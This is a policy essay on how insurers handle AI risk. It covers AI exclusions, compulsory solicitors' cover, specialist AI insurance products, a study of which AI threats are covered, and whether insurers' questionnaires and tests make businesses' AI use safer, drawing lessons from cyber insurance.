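An insurer that covers AI losses investigates claims and can find out which controls failed. Lawyers' insurers know that AI claims are rising because their policies have not excluded them. An insurer that excludes AI will see fewer AI claims and has less reason to ask about AI on its application form. The lack of loss data, which was a reason for the exclusion, then continues.

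Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that traditional underwriters were growing concerned about AI as they paid claims while "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand".

Insurers can learn a little from losses they don't cover. Testudo has tracked 720 US incidents in which courts or other authorities disciplined lawyers over filings with AI-invented content, according to Insurance Insider US. But a sanctions order may not show whether the firm had a review policy or what the mistake cost the client. An insurer paying a claim can demand that information. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and use the findings to improve underwriting.

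They also argue that loss statistics for AI go out of date quickly, because the length of tasks an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. If they are right, an insurer that keeps an exclusion until it has enough data may never feel ready to drop it. In the meantime, it mainly misses out on recent, detailed knowledge of how failures happen, which it would also need to write better questions.

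### Solicitors' compulsory cover

Insurers of law firms in England and Wales have much less freedom to exclude AI. The Solicitors Regulation Authority sets minimum terms for the professional indemnity insurance that these firms must buy. The terms require cover for civil liability arising from a firm's legal work and allow only the exclusions they list. That list has not included AI, so an insurer could not add wording like Berkley's to the compulsory cover, only to any extra cover the firm buys.

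The terms also stop an insurer from voiding the compulsory policy over a false answer, even a dishonest one, although it may seek repayment from those responsible. Clients stay protected if a firm misdescribes its AI use, but the insurer can't threaten rescission. It has to rely on its choice of which firms to insure, what to charge them and how much of each claim the firm must pay. An insurer that can't exclude AI losses from the policy also has more reason to find out how likely they are, which may help explain why one firm owner found so many AI questions on a renewal form.

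### Insurance that covers AI by name

Some insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, meaning policy wording that expressly covers specified AI losses. These insurers differ widely in what they check before selling it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million in liability cover for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Leung and colleagues describe the cover as tied to an audit against AIUC-1, the company's own standard for agents. An applicant therefore has to satisfy an auditor as well as complete a form.

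Munich Re has sold a different kind of product, aiSure, since 2018. An AI supplier guarantees its customers a stated level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. If a supplier promised that its software would catch 95% of fraudulent payments, the parties would need to agree on how to measure that rate before pricing the guarantee. Leung and colleagues report that the premium rises with use, that Munich Re caps its payout on each guarantee, and that regular reporting can reveal a decline in performance early. A yearly application could easily miss such a decline.

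Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026, targets businesses that use other companies' AI, such as a retailer with a purchased chatbot. Before the launch, Big I reported that the policy would cover AI errors, injury, property damage, data disclosure, and defamation, copyright and trademark claims. So it could cover the trademark version of the AI-drafted advertisement, which a standard general liability policy would not. Testudo chose a lighter process than AIUC's and promised no "invasive, time-consuming audits". It would probably learn less about a customer's controls as a result, but many small companies would never buy a policy that required an audit.

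Trout and colleagues want underwriters to rely more on tests of the AI system itself, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail. Trout works for AIUC, which benefits if insurers come to expect such tests. Still, a test can measure error rates that a questionnaire may miss. An applicant can truthfully say that it monitors its chatbot for false promises without knowing how often the chatbot makes them. A tester could send the chatbot 1,000 invented customer requests and find that it offers a nonexistent discount in five of them. An underwriter can use that 0.5% error rate to set a price, at least until the company changes the model or its instructions.

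### Which AI risks have cover?

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions as the market stood in May 2026. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 pairings, using public material such as product pages, regulatory filings and press reports.

| Public position | Pairings | Share of all pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% |
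| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% |

Among the 461 pairings with a position, 52.7% were expressly covered. That figure doesn't measure a typical business's cover, because 14 of the 26 items are specialist AI products or endorsements, which most businesses may not have bought. Leung and colleagues call it an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if the seller's marketing named it, even though the policy might be narrower.

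The results are more useful for comparing risks. Several products expressly cover invented output, copyright infringement and gradual decline in a model's accuracy. None expressly covers "shadow AI", meaning employees' use of tools their employer hasn't approved, and several exclusions apply to it. Underwriters ask about unapproved tools, but a company that admits its employees use them would struggle to buy cover that expressly includes that use. No product covers the losses that would accumulate across many insurers' customers if one major AI model failed.

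Berkley's exclusion accounts for 39 of the excluded pairings, and exclusions for architects and engineers account for 33. The ISO endorsements account for only three, because Leung and colleagues counted only the threats that the wording directly names. They expect the endorsements to exclude more pairings in practice.

One loss can also fall into several categories. If criminals use a fake video of an executive to trick an employee into sending money, a specialist endorsement may expressly cover the cost of responding, while cover for the stolen money depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. Deepfake fraud of this kind was the most frequent recent threat in a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, yet only three products expressly covered it. Seven covered gradual decline in a model's accuracy, for which the study recorded no incidents. Such a decline may rarely make the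 news even when it is expensive, but the mismatch suggests that insurers have so far favored the AI risks they can measure over the most frequent ones.

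## Do insurers' questions make AI use safer?

An insurer's question about AI makes a company safer only if the company then takes a precaution it would otherwise have skipped. Insurance also gives companies a reason to be less careful. The useful comparison is therefore between companies that buy cover and answer the questions, and the same companies without insurance. Researchers have argued for years about the usual result of that comparison, mostly using evidence from other kinds of insurance.

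### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government because they are better at collecting information about risk. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they gave two reasons why insurers want safer customers. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut its prices and win business. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer also keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss the customer avoids.

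One example is LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other cars, but the buyer pays the whole cost, so drivers buy too few. An insurer that covers many cars gains from the wider deterrence, and insurers often gave a 20% discount for the device. The AI equivalent might be a detailed report of a fault in a widely used chatbot, which would help every other business using the chatbot but do little for the business that wrote the report.

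Ben-Shahar and Logue also defend insurers that check answers only after a claim. They argue that investigating the few customers who claim is cheaper than verifying every application, and that the threat of losing cover should keep the rest honest. They accept that an insurer could abuse this by asking vague questions, and expect the courts to deal with it. Their argument is weaker for AI tools that staff are hiding, though the threat of losing cover may persuade a manager to look for them.

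Skeptics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who published an influential critique in 2022, point to insurers that underpriced risks to gain market share, or that encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. They also object that much of what looks like regulation only repairs damage that insurance caused. For example, a firm might stop reviewing its chatbot's answers because it is insured. If its insurer then makes it resume the reviews, nobody is safer than before the firm bought the policy.

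### Trout's test

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates.

Insurers can make companies more careful only where uninsured companies take too little care. One common reason they do is that a company can't afford to pay for the harm it might cause, which lawyers call being "judgment-proof". Other reasons include competitive pressure, overconfident managers and the hope of a government bailout. Whether insurers then increase care depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organized.

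Trout sees the most potential for insurance to make AI safer in rare disasters that harm outsiders and cost more than $100 million. He sees much less in small risks and in "product accidents", which harm a company's own customers. Those customers can leave a careless company, so companies already have some reason to prevent such accidents. He therefore suggests a narrow insurance mandate for the developers of the most advanced AI, focused on catastrophes.

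Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit if policymakers accepted his argument, though he says he completed the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it.

His argument concerns AI developers, and he does not extend it to ordinary businesses that answer insurers' questions about AI. Applying it to them gives a mostly discouraging result, because many of their AI losses are small and fall on customers. The Air Canada chatbot case cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. If a retailer's chatbot invents discounts, angry customers will soon complain, whether or not the retailer has insurance.

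Insurers' questions have more potential to make AI use safer where AI harms people who aren't customers. If an employer's AI wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can't punish the employer by shopping elsewhere. But an applicant who never learns what happened won't sue either, so the insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to ask about the hiring tool.

Small businesses may offer the best opportunity to make AI use safer because so many are judgment-proof. Staff review would save the hypothetical firm described earlier, which has $500,000 in assets, far more if it had accurately priced insurance than if it had none. But the firm has no financial reason to pay $66,700 for cover when its own expected loss is only $10,000, or 2% of its assets. This is why Trout says judgment-proof companies buy enough cover only if someone makes them.

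Customers sometimes push firms to buy insurance by demanding proof of cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this practice as routine. A small software firm might therefore buy a policy to win a contract and face an insurer's questions about AI that it would otherwise have avoided.

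### The warning from cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers never did this and that AI insurers probably won't either.

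Most cyber insurers reportedly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. This may keep the insurer solvent, but a company that improves its security pays the same as before. Insurers rely on long questionnaires that miss important details, such as whether a company that uses multi-factor authentication forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

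Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that these questionnaires survive because insurers compete for customers. Insurers also don't always learn from claims. The lawyers they provide after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will end up requiring "symbolic safeguards" that help in a lawsuit but do little for safety.

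Some AI cover already fits their prediction. Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that technology companies can buy standard errors-and-omissions insurance with an AI endorsement without having their AI assessed. Insurers price it on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims. He notes that Cowbell, a cyber insurer, added AI factors to its risk ratings in July 2026, so not every insurer skips such an assessment.

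In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers broadly agree on requiring a few controls, including multi-factor authentication. He thinks AI insurers could do the same, partly because testing a live AI system is cheap. He agrees that lawyers can hinder learning from incidents, and thinks only changes in the law will fix that.

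Trout also argues that even crudely priced premiums can reduce risk. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's activity, a developer that expands recklessly will pay more even if its insurer can't judge its safeguards. This argument is less convincing for businesses that only use AI. A law firm could have AI draft ten times as many documents without earning more revenue, so a premium based on revenue would not change. An insurer would have to ask how much work the AI does and set the premium accordingly.

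### What happened to the questions

Forms from one insurer, Beazley, show how cyber questions changed. In its standard application, Beazley (2017) asked about firewalls, encryption and staff training, among other things, and whether the applicant had received an extortion demand in the past five years. Beazley's *Ransomware Supplemental Application* (August 2020) added 27 questions.

| Subject | 2017 application | 2020 ransomware supplement |
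|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | No question | Whether the company enforces it for email on personal devices and for accounts with special privileges |
| Detecting intruders | Whether network monitoring gives usable alerts | Whether the company also runs detection software on individual machines |
| Backups | How often the company backs up, where it stores copies and how fast it can restore them | Whether copies are offline or in a purpose-built cloud service, and whether a test restoration succeeded in the past six months |
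| Malicious email | Whether staff who send payments get yearly anti-fraud training | Whether the company screens attachments and links, and how often all staff get phishing training |

The newer questions are harder to satisfy with paperwork. A company can describe its backups without having restored one, but it can't truthfully report a successful test unless it ran one. The timing suggests Beazley learned this from ransomware losses, which had been rising since 2019. AI insurers may also need a run of expensive claims before they know what to ask. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

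Beazley's forms don't show whether its customers became safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Beazley's form suggests that at least one major insurer didn't ask about it until the late 2010s or afterwards. By 2022 most insurers required it, which probably pushed some companies to adopt it, although ransomware also gave them a strong reason to.

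### Do the answers predict claims?

The broker Marsh McLennan has the data to test this. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* combined the company's cyber claims records with security questionnaires that clients had completed about themselves, according to Computer Weekly. The strongest result was for automated "hardening", which applies secure settings to servers and other systems. Marsh McLennan (2023) reported that organizations that used it were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident.

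A later analysis, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reports a much smaller number. Organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event.

So some answers do seem to indicate risk, even though applicants supply them. But a company that hardens its servers automatically is probably well run in other ways, and the comparison may attribute the benefits of all of them to hardening. An insurer can still use the answer to set a price, because a sign of good management is useful even if it prevents nothing by itself. But a company that starts holding rehearsals just to please its insurer may see much less than a 13% benefit.

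Marsh McLennan's clients may also differ from other businesses, and the company sells cyber-risk advice and arranges cyber insurance. Above all, its analysts compared companies that had a control with companies that lacked it. To find out whether insurers' questions improve security, they would have to compare companies asked about a control with similar companies that were not asked.

Insurers can also measure some cyber risks without asking. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organizations that had suffered incidents with others that had not. It found a statistically significant correlation between the incidents and measurements from Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security.

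### Why AI may be harder

Insurers can learn little about how a company controls its AI by scanning its systems from outside. Proeve points out that a scan might show how well a public chatbot resists hidden instructions, but not what an internal AI agent has permission to do or which payments need a person's approval. Insurers therefore depend more on the applicant's word. Proeve recalls that applicants for cyber insurance often said they used multi-factor authentication but "half the time" had not set it up properly. This is his impression from working in the business, and he gives no data for it.

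He adds that insurers have a reason not to inspect customers too closely. If an insurer finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it, the customer may sue. He learned this at an agency that underwrote cyber insurance, and he expects the problem to be worse with AI because weaknesses are harder to define and may have no patch.

Many AI controls are also easier to fake than a requirement for a second proof of identity, which an inspector can check. A firm could report "human oversight" whether an expert tests every claim in a document or a clerk approves 500 documents an hour. Lawyers' insurers mainly ask whether a firm has an AI policy, so they learn even less about what the staff do.

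Insurers have little data for improving their questions. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants by the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London. The survey found that underwriters collected little information about customers' AI use. Proeve says he has not seen anyone publicly show that a measurement of an AI system predicts how often losses occur and what they cost.

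AI also changes too fast for a yearly insurance application to keep up with, but some controls should still work when the model changes. A rule that a person must approve any payment above $10,000 works much the same way whichever model proposes the payment. Questions about such limits will probably stay useful longer than questions about a particular model's accuracy.

### Can insurers test the AI instead?

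Better tests would reduce insurers' dependence on applicants' answers, but the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current evaluations of AI models were "not fit for that purpose". Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarizes its reasons. Benchmarks measure how well a model performs set tasks, while insurers need to know how it fails in use. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmark questions, which inflates the scores. The tests also don't show whether one fault could affect many insured businesses at once.

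Benchmarks also don't measure how a business uses a model. Two retailers that buy the same model have the same benchmark score, even if one lets it issue refunds unsupervised and the other has staff approve each refund. An insurer of ordinary businesses therefore needs to test each business's whole system, including the people.

Trout's preferred method, in which testers attack the live system, comes closer to this and works well for frequent mistakes. But if a chatbot makes a ruinous mistake once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 typical conversations has only about a 1% chance of catching it. Testing can also be expensive. Risk & Insurance reports that running one broad set of benchmarks on a single model cost just under $5,000. Insurers could spread that cost across everyone who uses the model, but a test of one company's own system might cost more than a small policy's premium.

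Erin Kenneally, who runs a company called DLTASKOP, makes a related complaint that the standard cyber controls insurers already know would not have helped in 92% of AI incidents. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* that Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard control would have prevented or substantially reduced the harm. She found no applicable control for 329 of them and partial help for the other 28.

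Kenneally's figure rests on her own judgment of publicly reported incidents, which may differ considerably from insurance claims. DLTASKOP aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if they distrust their existing methods. Still, a high figure is to be expected, because cyber controls are mostly meant to keep intruders out, and no intruder is involved when a lawyer files a citation that an AI invented. Kenneally's count is a good reason for insurers not to reuse their cyber forms for AI, but it doesn't show whether questions written for AI would work better.

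### Proposals for stronger checks

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers require AI risk management before they grant full cover. Companies would need to document their models, test them for bias and attacks, and plan for incidents. The article takes cyber insurance as its model and describes it as a central motive for better security, but cites no data for this. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right about cyber insurance, many companies would produce the documents and change little else.

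CSIS puts more weight on verification, and wants governments to license independent organizations to check companies' AI against auditable standards, so that underwriters can rely on the results. Proeve notes that some insurers of AI have a conflict of interest because they evaluate the systems themselves, and independent verifiers would help with this too. But a company that chooses and pays its own verifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and the license would give underwriters little assurance unless the government withdrew it from verifiers that passed unsafe systems.

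CSIS also proposes a national database of AI incidents, a working group of federal and state officials to deal with exclusions, and plans for a federal backstop against catastrophic losses. The database has the widest support. Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require companies to report AI incidents, and Trout wants incident data standardized and shared. Insurers could learn from the reports which failures are common and, if the reports were detailed enough, which controls had been in place.

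Even with better information, insurers would still serve their own interests. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. It responds that legislation has often come too late or not at all, and that underwriters did more than Congress to shape companies' cybersecurity. But acting faster than legislators is not much of an advantage if an insurer's interests differ from the public's. *The Dark Side of Insurance* gives the example of ransom payments, which can limit one customer's loss while funding attacks on other companies.

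An AI insurer could face a similar choice over a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. Fixing the chatbot would reduce claims. A prominent warning not to rely on it might reduce them almost as much for far less money, but customers would still get wrong answers.
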